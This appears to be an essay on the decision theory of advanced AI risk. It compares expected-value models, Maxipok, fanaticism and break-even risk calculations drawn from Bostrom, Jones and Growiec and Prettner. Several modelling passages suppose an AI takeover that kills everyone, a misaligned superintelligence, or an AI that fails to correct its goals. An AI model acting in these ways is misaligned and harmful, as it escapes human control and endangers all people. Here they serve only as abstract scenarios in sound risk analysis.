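The size of the move matters only relative to how wrong the estimate could be. Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of the ordinary future is between 35 and 55 percent, flourishing between 15 and 25 percent, and the worst ending between 0.1 and 5 percent. If each probability varies in turn, with extinction making up the difference, the value of Build ranges from 1.35 to 1.55 for the ordinary future, from 0.95 to 1.95 for flourishing, and from −2.55 to 2.35 for the worst ending. Analysts often draw these ranges as horizontal bars with the longest on top, called a tornado diagram because of its shape. Here the least likely ending has the longest bar. Better evidence about the ordinary future would not change this choice, since Build wins at both ends of that range.

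Changing one input at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. If the probability of flourishing falls to 18 percent, Build is still worth 1.25. If the probability of the worst ending rises to 1.3 percent, Build is still worth 1.15. But if both change, Build is worth 0.95 and Hold is the better choice. These errors may well occur together, since careless development could make good endings rarer and terrible ones more common. This is another reason to test whole sets of numbers that somebody might believe.

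### Stakes and influence

The branch with the most value at stake isn't always the best one to work on. In an invented example, the world is going to choose Build and a charitable foundation wants to improve the result. The table shows how much complete success at various projects would add to the expected value.

| Project, if it succeeded completely | Gain |
|---|---|
| Every ordinary future becomes a flourishing one | 4.05 |
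| Extinction becomes an average surviving future (worth 3.77) | 1.28 |
| The worst ending becomes extinction | 1.00 |
| Extinction becomes an ordinary future | 0.34 |

These stakes assume complete success, which no foundation will achieve. A foundation should compare its *influence*, the change its own money would make. If it could turn one in twenty ordinary futures into flourishing ones, it would gain about 0.20. If the foundation could use the same money to halve the probability of the worst ending, it would gain 0.50 and should do that, even though the stakes are four times smaller. But if it could cut that probability by only a tenth, it would gain 0.10 and should work on ordinary futures instead.

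Arguments about priorities often confuse the size of a problem with how much anyone can do about it. One person says that a problem is enormous, another says that nobody can do much about it, and both may be right.

### Making survival the only goal

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *Maxipok* in 2002 and restated it in 2013. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is attractive because people can apply it without working out how good those outcomes would be.

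In the worked tree, a rule that maximizes the chance of avoiding catastrophe selects Hold, which is certain to avoid one, over Build, which does so 65 percent of the time. It would select Hold even if flourishing were worth a million. The rule also assigns no value to the foundation's turning the worst ending into extinction, since both are catastrophes, or ordinary futures into flourishing ones, since both are acceptable.

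*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) splits the benefit of an action into two parts to show what Maxipok leaves out. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if we do nothing special, and K₀ the average value of the future if we avoid it. The action changes these to P₁ and K₁. With catastrophe counted as zero, the gain is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the benefit from making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit from making surviving futures better. In the paper's main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. Maxipok recommends this government even though, if the future is otherwise worth 1, the gain is negative: 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04.

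The example depends on the risk of extinction being low. If it were above 5 percent, the government would be worth having, and many estimates of the risk from AI are higher than that. The formula also fails when some catastrophes are far worse than extinction, because it counts every catastrophe as zero.

Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. If so, how good the future is depends almost entirely on which group we end up in. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one, as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough.

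*Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might arrange never to hear arguments that could change his mind. Different groups could also divide up space, so that the value of the future depended on how much space the better groups controlled. Small changes in their shares would then matter a great deal, even if they prevented no catastrophe. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds that early choices, such as which values developers give to transformative AI, could have permanent effects.

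The example of the dictator makes it hard to believe that only two kinds of future are possible. It is much less clear that anyone today can move the future towards the better end of the range in a way that lasts for millions of years. Preventing extinction has an advantage here, because its effect lasts at least until the next threat.

### Improving the futures in which people survive

MacAskill's example compares the stakes when survival has a probability of 80 percent and surviving futures get 10 percent of the attainable value. Under these assumptions, achieving perfect quality would gain 36 times as much value as achieving perfect safety. Raising quality from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.10.

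If S is the probability of survival and F is the average share of attainable value in surviving futures, the ratio is

[S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]

The ratio is the odds of survival divided by the odds form of quality. MacAskill's numbers give 4 ÷ ⅑ = 36. With survival at 99 percent and quality at 1 percent, he gets 9,801. But the worked tree has a 65 percent chance of survival and an average quality of 3.77 out of 10 in surviving futures, so its ratio is only about 3, setting aside the extra harm of the worst ending. Someone who agrees with MacAskill about quality but gives humanity a 5 percent chance of survival gets a ratio of about 0.47, which means survival has the larger stakes. Much of the dispute about the two priorities therefore comes from different estimates of p(doom).

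To measure influence, we look at the effect of small changes. On MacAskill's numbers, one extra percentage point of quality is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. Work on survival would still be the better choice if the same budget could add more than eight points of survival for every point of quality. MacAskill doesn't know the real ratio, and is confident only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in importance.

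He gives two more reasons to favour quality. Most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, so they neglect the quality of the distant future more than survival. And a world that needs rescuing at the last moment is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average. That could make the rescue much less valuable. In the foundation's table, replacing extinction with an average surviving future is worth 1.28, but replacing it with an ordinary one is worth 0.34.

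### Preventing the worst endings

In the worked tree, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst ending to extinction is worth ten times as much as moving one from extinction to flourishing, which is a strong reason to work on the worst ending first. This result depends on the invented value of −100 for the worst ending, but many people who weigh suffering heavily would choose a number at least as extreme.

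MacAskill suspects that creating more good is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create terrible ones. He also thinks it is hard to find work that reliably reduces the risk of extreme suffering, and notes that many specialists in this have concluded they are "clueless".

Cluelessness here means being unable to tell whether an action helps or harms overall. Suppose a project teaches AI systems in great detail what people care about, making flourishing ten percentage points more likely and extinction ten points less likely. This adds 1.0 to Build. But an AI with that knowledge could also hurt people more effectively if someone turned it against them. If the project also shifts just one percentage point from extinction to the worst ending, that cancels the entire gain. Nobody can currently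 estimate such side effects to within a percentage point. This is a serious problem for people who prioritise the worst endings, and also for everyone else, because their projects might accidentally change how likely those endings are.

### Acting as if success is possible

Someone who expects catastrophe might plan only for the worlds where effort can succeed. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that making AI safe is so difficult that nothing will work, and a 10 percent chance that it is manageable. A project that raises the chance of survival in the manageable worlds from 40 to 60 percent adds two percentage points to the overall chance of survival. No project changes the outcome in the hopeless worlds, so the planner can ignore them when choosing between projects.

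This reasoning about influence is sound but easy to abuse. In *MIRI announces new “Death With Dignity” strategy*, published in April 2022, Yudkowsky expected humanity not to survive and proposed working to improve its odds anyway. He warned readers against basing their plans on a comforting assumption, because people tend to do it more than once. If a plan assumes slow progress, cooperative governments and an easy technical problem, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of being true, there is only a 2.7 percent chance that all three are. If the plan raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points in that case and lowers it by one point in every other, it lowers the overall chance by about 0.7 points.

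Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a good player plays the hand to take advantage of it if it comes. Ladish thought this was a healthier way to think about the situation than preparing to lose well.

The two attitudes recommend many of the same actions, but Yudkowsky's measure of dignity can mislead. He used the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a very small chance always adds about the same amount of dignity. Going from 1 to 2 percent adds about as much as going from 0.001 to 0.002 percent, though it raises the chance of survival by a thousand times as much. Planners who ignore "hopeless" worlds can also overlook the worst outcomes. Even if nobody can prevent a catastrophe, people may be able to influence whether it is extinction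 or something worse.

### When a tiny probability outweighs everything else

A branch with a large enough value can decide the answer however unlikely it is. The best-known illustration is *Pascal's mugging*, which Yudkowsky named. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. Suppose you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. If he offers ten trillion times what your wallet is worth to you, maximizing expected value means handing it over. If you still refuse because his story is too unlikely, he can increase the offer.

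One reply to the mugger is that the bigger a promise is, the less you should believe it. This works only if your belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and nothing guarantees that it will.

The same problem arises with the long-term future. Suppose happiness has an upper limit that a wonderful society around one star nearly reaches, while suffering has no limit and grows with the number of victims. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that about 10²² star systems are within reach. A future that filled them all with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the wonderful society is good, so even a one-in-10²² chance of it would make human survival bad on average. The paper uses this to argue against such a theory of value.

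Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations *fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. In his example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that would certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

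Wilkinson also finds this counterintuitive, but he doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger consequences than accepting it.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain one of them with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving him ten years. The devil then keeps offering new trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that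 night.

Anyone who wants to avoid this ending must either refuse some trade or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the final ticket *reckless* and refusing a trade *timid*, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, justifies a slight drop in its probability. Under expected value theory, a person is reckless if the value of the prizes has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

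One problem with an upper limit on total value is that the best choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because the happiness the universe already contains affects how close it is to the limit. Wilkinson adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may refuse a risky option because they haven't studied a distant civilisation, even though they know they would prefer that option whatever they learned.

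These arguments don't settle the matter. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) finds that the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions support it. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that refusing every fanatical gamble is untenable, but that people may reasonably leave some unranked.

#### Ignoring small probabilities

According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that we ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This lets us refuse the mugger, but the result depends on how we draw the tree. Suppose we ignore everything below one in a million. If someone splits the worst ending, which has a probability of 1 percent, into 20,000 slightly different and equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in two million, and we ignore them all. A defender can require us to group similar endings first, but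 then has to say which endings are similar.

Small risks also add up across people. If a million laboratories each ignore an independent one-in-two-million chance of starting a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 percent. So a rule for ignoring small probabilities has to apply to everyone's choices together.

#### Tarsney on background uncertainty

In his earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tried to explain why we should usually follow expected value but may refuse the mugger. He starts from a weaker rule based on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another, and so is clearly better, if it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value and a better chance of reaching some levels.

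Suppose one option is a certain gain of 1 and the other is a 10 percent chance of gaining 20. Neither dominates, because the certain gain is more likely to gain at least 1 and the gamble is more likely to gain at least 20. But the value of the world also depends on many things that the choice doesn't affect. If this background value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, it has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 500. Adding the certain gain raises that chance to 50.1 percent. Adding the gamble raises it to 50.2 percent, because one time in ten it adds 20, which improves the chance by two percentage points.

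The gamble dominates only if it does at least as well as the certain gain at every level, which requires a background with long tails rather than fixed ends. Given enough such uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates in many ordinary cases. But a one-in-100-billion chance of gaining a trillion, which has an expected gain of 10, barely changes the chance of exceeding 500. The certain gain raises that chance more, so a person may reasonably take it. Tarsney's approach therefore gives a reason to treat moderate and minute probabilities differently without choosing a cut-off. However, it requires great uncertainty about the background, and people who care only about the difference they make themselves may think the background is irrelevant.

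The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more relaxed reply in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He says we can stop using formal decision theory when it gives absurd results, since people managed without it for most of history. That seems reasonable for the devil's tickets, but it is less helpful for deciding at what point between ordinary medical risks and the tickets the theory stops working.

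### Risks of several percent

Most arguments for taking AI risk seriously don't depend on fanaticism. The worst ending in the worked tree has a probability of 1 percent, 10,000 times a one-in-a-million cut-off, and Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5 percent. People insure their houses and wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks, and they would be right to do so even if value had an upper limit.

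The worked tree shows when an argument against building would become fanatical. If the worst ending had a probability of one in a million and the rest of its probability moved to extinction, Build would be worth about 2.45. The worst ending could then reverse the choice only if its value were below about −1.45 million. An opponent of building who relied on such a number would need the disputed arguments above, but one who thinks extinction is 60 percent likely could oppose building without them.

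Some risks fall between these extremes. Around 2000, physicists considered whether a particle collider might create matter that destroyed the Earth, and some were reassured by a bound of 1 in 50,000 on the probability. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls objecting that this bound allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths. But before using probability times impact to decide whether a frightening hypothesis deserves action, he wants sound bounds on the numbers and a search for other hypotheses that would score as high. The search matters because a precaution with a tiny chance of preventing a disaster may be at least as likely to cause one.

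Even if catastrophe is likely, one person may not be able to change its probability much. A government might reduce the risk from AI by several percentage points, while a single engineer or donor might reduce it by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 800 lives on average, not counting future generations. But the individual's effort will almost certainly make no difference, so the individual, unlike the government, has to accept a long shot. Voters in large elections do much the same. Someone who rejects long shots entirely could decline to spend a career on AI safety and still think the government should act.

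### How people judge extinction

Whether extinction decides an answer depends partly on how much worse it is than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes to raise this question, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned his comparison into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described a world with no catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80 percent of people, and one where it kills everyone. People who ranked these in the expected order then said which gap was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying or the one between 80 percent and everyone dying. Choosing the second gap meant that they found extinction uniquely bad.

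The researchers randomly gave people different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. In the last, if anyone survived, humanity was certain to eventually enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

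| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 students. All the differences from the standard version were statistically significant, except for the sterilisation version in the American sample. Among a small group of people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 who answered the standard version found extinction uniquely bad.

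Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder was only a few sentences long and roughly doubled the percentage, which supports this. But the standard answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On a person-affecting view, the first 80 percent of deaths are about four times as bad as the last 20 percent, whatever happens in the distant future. The version with the wonderful future also guarantees recovery and utopia, which no real decision about AI can do. It includes an extra sentence about extinction destroying all human knowledge and culture, which may account for some of its effect.

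People's estimates of the risk of human extinction aren't especially low. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, they gave medians of 30 and 40 percent. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

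Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required from 20 to 9.5 percent, but they gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it with other issues. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value also left priorities unchanged, although it reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent.

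This may mean that people set their priorities without much calculation. It may also reflect their beliefs about how much the risk can be reduced. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely, but that extra money would barely reduce the risk, can sensibly put healthcare first. In one American sample, 92 percent agreed that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask how large they thought the reduction would be.

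## Calculating how much risk the good endings can justify

The *break-even risk* is the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building are equally good. Someone who accepts the values and the expected-value rule behind the figure should build if they think the real probability is lower, and not build if they think it is higher. Published break-even risks range from about a thousandth of one percent to 97 percent. They all come from the same short formula, so we can trace the differences to particular assumptions.

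### The formula

Let H be the value of holding and S the average value of building when no catastrophe follows. If a catastrophe has a probability of p and a value of zero, building is worth (1 − p)S. It beats holding when (1 − p)S is greater than H, which means

p < 1 − H/S

Only the ratio of the two values matters:

| Success compared with holding | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1.01 times as good | 1% |
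| 1.1 times | 9% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 35 times | 97% |
| 350 times | 99.7% |

As the value of success increases, the break-even risk rises quickly at first and then levels off. Two people who disagree about whether success would be 35 or 350 times as good as holding will have nearly the same break-even risk. But if they disagree about whether it would be 1.1 times or twice as good, one will reject a 10 percent risk and the other will accept a 49 percent risk.

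S has to be the average value of all endings without a catastrophe. In the worked tree, most of these endings under Build are ordinary, so the average is 3.77, which gives a break-even risk of 73 percent. Using only the value of flourishing, which is 10, would give 90 percent.

If a catastrophe has some other value D, the condition becomes

p < (S − H)/(S − D)

With the worked tree's average of −2.86 for D, the break-even risk falls to 42 percent. The published models all set D at zero.

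### What longer lives could justify

Bostrom's 97 percent comes from comparing 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to about 1,400 after success, since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that new medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If success added only 20 years, for example because ageing turned out to be incurable, the same calculation would give 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

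His more general version uses death rates and quality of life. A person with a constant annual risk of death m lives 1/m more years on average, so 40 years corresponds to a risk of 2.5 percent a year and 1,400 years to about 0.07 percent. If m₀ and q₀ are the death rate and quality of life before superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ are the same things afterwards, building increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when

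p < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Bostrom also considers discounting, which gives a year of life less weight the later it comes. In his timing models he uses a typical rate of 3 percent a year, and we can apply the same rate to the choice between building now and never building. We can also consider the possibility that ordinary medicine could end ageing without superintelligence.

| Change to Bostrom's assumptions | Holding | Success | Break-even risk |
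|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 40 | 2,800 | 98.6% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 10% chance of 1,400 years without AI | 176 | 1,400 | 87% |
| 3% annual discount | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |

Discounting more than halves the break-even risk because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The model already allows for the chance of dying before then, so the discount reflects pure impatience, which is a disputable reason to value later years less. But the undiscounted figure of 97 percent relies on valuing a person's thousandth year as highly as their next one.

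The simple model also relies on a willingness to gamble that few people have. In that model, a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails is a fair bet, but Bostrom expects that few would accept it. He therefore adds a version in which extra years lose value as a life gets longer, at a rate taken from health economics. In this version, a person would accept up to a 40 percent risk of death to double their remaining life.

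Readers can put in their own answer. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes slightly more than five doublings. If someone feels the same way about each doubling, their answer for one determines their break-even risk for the whole gain:

| Highest risk of death accepted to double remaining life | Break-even risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

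Few people have thought about such a bet, so their answers may be unreliable. Still, someone who would refuse a 10 percent risk of death to live twice as long can't consistently accept a 50 percent risk to live 35 times as long, unless they value later doublings more than the first.

The risk in Bostrom's model is the probability that AI kills everyone. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be even higher than that of extinction, plausibly as high as 100 percent on his assumptions. This holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

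### What higher consumption could justify

If AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, the amount of risk worth taking depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The journal version of Jones's paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), shows this with a model of how long a planner should use a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption and adds the same small risk of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of the consumption reached, according to notes on a talk by Jones (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023).

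Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. With Jones's figures for the value of life, utility today is 6. At θ = 1, where utility is logarithmic, each year of growth adds 0.1 to utility. Each year of use also carries an expected loss of 1 percent of utility, which is 0.06 at first. The planner keeps using the AI for 40 years, until utility reaches 10 and the expected loss has also risen to 0.1. Consumption is then about 55 times its starting level, and the total risk of extinction over those years is 33 percent.

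At θ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and each year of growth adds less than the one before. The planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of about 4 percent. Both planners have the same technology and put the same value on life today, and they differ only in how much utility they would get from being richer.

The total risk that a planner accepts also depends on how dangerous each year is. At θ = 1, if the annual risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the planner would lose 0.12 of utility in the first year and gain only 0.1, so the planner would never start. If it were half a percent, the planner would continue for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50 percent. Safer AI can lead the planner to accept more total risk, because continuing for longer becomes worthwhile. The 33 percent is therefore not a general limit on the total risk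 this planner would accept.

Jones also considers a single risk at the start, followed by a permanently better future. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a reader of the paper described his break-even figures as a calculation of what Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter". The figures vary with risk aversion, growth, and how far AI reduces the death rate.

A simplified version of this model shows how much the death rate matters. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* gives an example in which AI raises growth from about 2 to 10 percent and halves the death rate from about 1 to 0.5 percent, so that people live for 200 years on average. For a person who counts only their own lifetime and doesn't discount the future, Jones's utilities give these break-even risks:

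| What AI provides | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 50% | 3.5% |
| Longer life | 60% | 51% |
| Both | 85% | 52% |

In the second column, nearly all the tolerance for risk comes from longer life, because extra years don't run into the ceiling on utility. Even infinite consumption from the first day, without longer life, would raise the 3.5 percent only to 4.8 percent. This explains how Jones's cautious planner and Bostrom's 97 percent can both follow from standard methods, because Bostrom's gain consists almost entirely of extra years.

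### Two assumptions behind the smallest numbers

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, AI does not take over and consumption grows safely by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over and either kills everyone at once or brings much faster growth that never ends. A planner adds up the discounted utility of all future years. With 30 percent growth after a takeover and a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risks are 45 percent at θ = 1, 0.28 percent at θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at θ = 2. One passage of the paper gives 0.0028 percent for θ = 1.5, but its results table and discussion both give 0.28 percent.

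At θ = 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Utility then grows by about 9 percent a year, faster than the discount shrinks it, so the total value of success is infinite. Any nonzero chance of success therefore has infinite expected value, while holding has only finite value. This is the kind of fanaticism that the devil's tickets illustrate, which is a good reason not to rely on the result.

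Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion (θ above 1) would tolerate almost no risk. But the small risks they calculate also depend on the starting level of consumption, which they set at today's level and measure as a multiple of the subsistence minimum. Their results at θ = 1, 1.5 and 2 all match a starting level of about 47,000 times the minimum, which implies a minimum of one dollar a year if people consume $47,000 a year.

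The figure of 47,000 looks like an amount in dollars that was never divided by a realistic minimum, since nobody can live on a dollar a year. The choice of minimum greatly affects the results. At θ = 1.5, people who consume 47,000 times the minimum already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility. AI could add at most the remaining half a percent, so no sensible planner would risk much for it. People who consume ten times the minimum have only 68 percent of the highest possible utility, so they have far more to gain.

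The next table keeps the growth and discount rates the same and changes only the point at which life becomes worth living. Its last column uses Jones's figures, in which a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

| θ | Growiec and Prettner (47,000 times the minimum) | Ten times the minimum | Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
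| 1 | 45% | 77% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

Greater risk aversion still lowers the break-even risk in every column, so the direction of Growiec and Prettner's result holds. But at θ = 2 the tolerable risk is thousands of times higher with either alternative. Growiec and Prettner vary risk aversion, growth and discounting widely in their tables but keep the starting level the same throughout, which makes their findings look more robust than they are.

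Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk also depends on growth and the planner's patience. At θ = 1, it would fall from 45 to about 9 percent if a takeover raised growth to only 5 percent a year. If the planner discounted the future by 0.2 percent a year instead of 3, it would rise to 88 percent, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the distant and very rich future that follows success.

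### Extinction that comes later

An AI might also serve people well for decades before it destroys them. Growiec and Prettner ask how late *certain* extinction would have to come for the planner to accept it in exchange for faster growth. At θ = 1.5, with 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, it would have to come at least 196 years after the takeover. If people consume ten times the minimum today, the same calculation gives 55 years.

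The planner would accept certain extinction because of discounting. At 3 percent a year, everything that happens more than 196 years from now has less than 0.3 percent of the weight of the whole future, so a small immediate gain can outweigh it. On an impersonal view that gives later lives equal weight, the planner would be making a terrible mistake.

Someone who cares more about the far future therefore accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, because they have more to gain if the gamble succeeds, but they also have more to lose if extinction follows centuries of prosperity. At θ = 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent nearly doubles the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, but it also moves the earliest acceptable date of extinction from 42 to 267 years after the takeover.

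In another case, Growiec and Prettner combine a 0.003 percent chance of extinction at the takeover with a chance that the AI fails to correct its goals, which would lead to extinction 50 years later. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of that failure. In a further case, the danger keeps increasing as people get richer, because the AI ignores the side effects of growth. Extinction is then certain eventually, and the planner at θ = 1.5 would refuse to build the AI unless the link between wealth and danger were almost zero.

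### How much to spend on removing the risk

The same models can be used to estimate what safety is worth to people who expect AI to arrive anyway. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of its consumption a planner would give up every year, forever, to have a perfectly safe takeover instead of a risky one. They report this for θ = 1 because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything or not build at all. The growth rate is again 30 percent and the discount rate 3 percent.

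| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of immediate extinction, then 1% chance of extinction after 50 years | 25% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction, then 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 93.9% |

In this model, giving up 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent chance of extinction is worthwhile because the economy grows extraordinarily fast. People who live on an eighth of their consumption reach any given standard of living about seven years later than they otherwise would, which is a modest loss over a future that never ends. Those seven years would still be dreadful, and the poverty would last much longer if growth turned out to be slower.

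The starting level of consumption affects these results less than it affects the break-even risks. If people start at ten times the minimum, the planner would still give up about 71 percent to remove the 10 percent risk.

Jones's 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* gives a more usable answer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing.

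If a year of life is worth $250,000 and people have 40 years left, a life is worth $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

But people shouldn't spend as much as they would pay for complete safety, because complete safety isn't available. If the first $10 billion removed most of the avoidable risk and the next $100 billion achieved nothing, people should stop at $10 billion, however much they valued their lives. The right budget depends on how much each additional dollar reduces the risk, which is an open question for AI.

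This uncertainty is a weak reason to keep budgets at their current level. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The figure has surely grown since, but 1 percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Even if the right amount is far below that, current spending could still be many times too low.

### Counting future generations

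Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors took a much stricter position in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argued that the benefits of AI could justify only negligible risks, so developers should proceed slowly and carefully until they have reduced the risks to that level. This position follows naturally from an impersonal view, on which a delay does very little harm.

Suppose humanity has a probability s of eventually reaching the same flourishing future if it waits to build advanced AI. Waiting is then worth about s times as much as success, so the break-even risk of building now is 1 − s. Building now is therefore worthwhile only if it is less likely to ruin the future than waiting is.

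How strict the limit is depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. If humanity would last 300,000 years under natural hazards alone, a century of waiting carries a risk of about 0.03 percent from those hazards, and between 0.3 and 3 percent once the weapons are included. A planner who could remove nearly all the danger from AI by waiting a century should therefore wait if building now carries a 5 percent risk.

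That supports Hendrycks and his co-authors against anyone who thinks a 5 or 10 percent risk is acceptable on impersonal grounds, but it doesn't quite support requiring the risk to be "negligible". If a century of waiting carries a 3 percent risk, then once the danger from AI is down to 1 percent, waiting another century to reach 0.001 percent would probably do more harm than good.

Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could also become a permanent ban. Humanity would then never get beyond an ordinary future and would lose most of its potential. If that had a 20 percent chance of happening, the impersonal break-even risk would be at least 20 percent. Supporters of strict limits therefore have to explain both how a pause would begin and how it would end.

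### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's paper drew a great deal of criticism when he published it. The most common complaint was that the person-affecting view settles the answer in advance. If only the people alive today matter, and only AI can save them from ageing, then they should obviously gamble on AI. Critics added that existing people care about more than how long they live. They also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue, which a count of life-years leaves out.

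Bostrom replied that the subtitle states the restriction to existing people, and that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct overall. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He had also planned an analysis from an impersonal perspective, but left it for later because the paper was already long. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

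The last reply is true but doesn't answer the critics. A person can give future generations much less weight than present ones and still think it would be a disaster if no future generations existed. Politicians spend most of their budgets on living voters, but hardly any would accept human extinction, even if everyone now alive had a pleasant life first.

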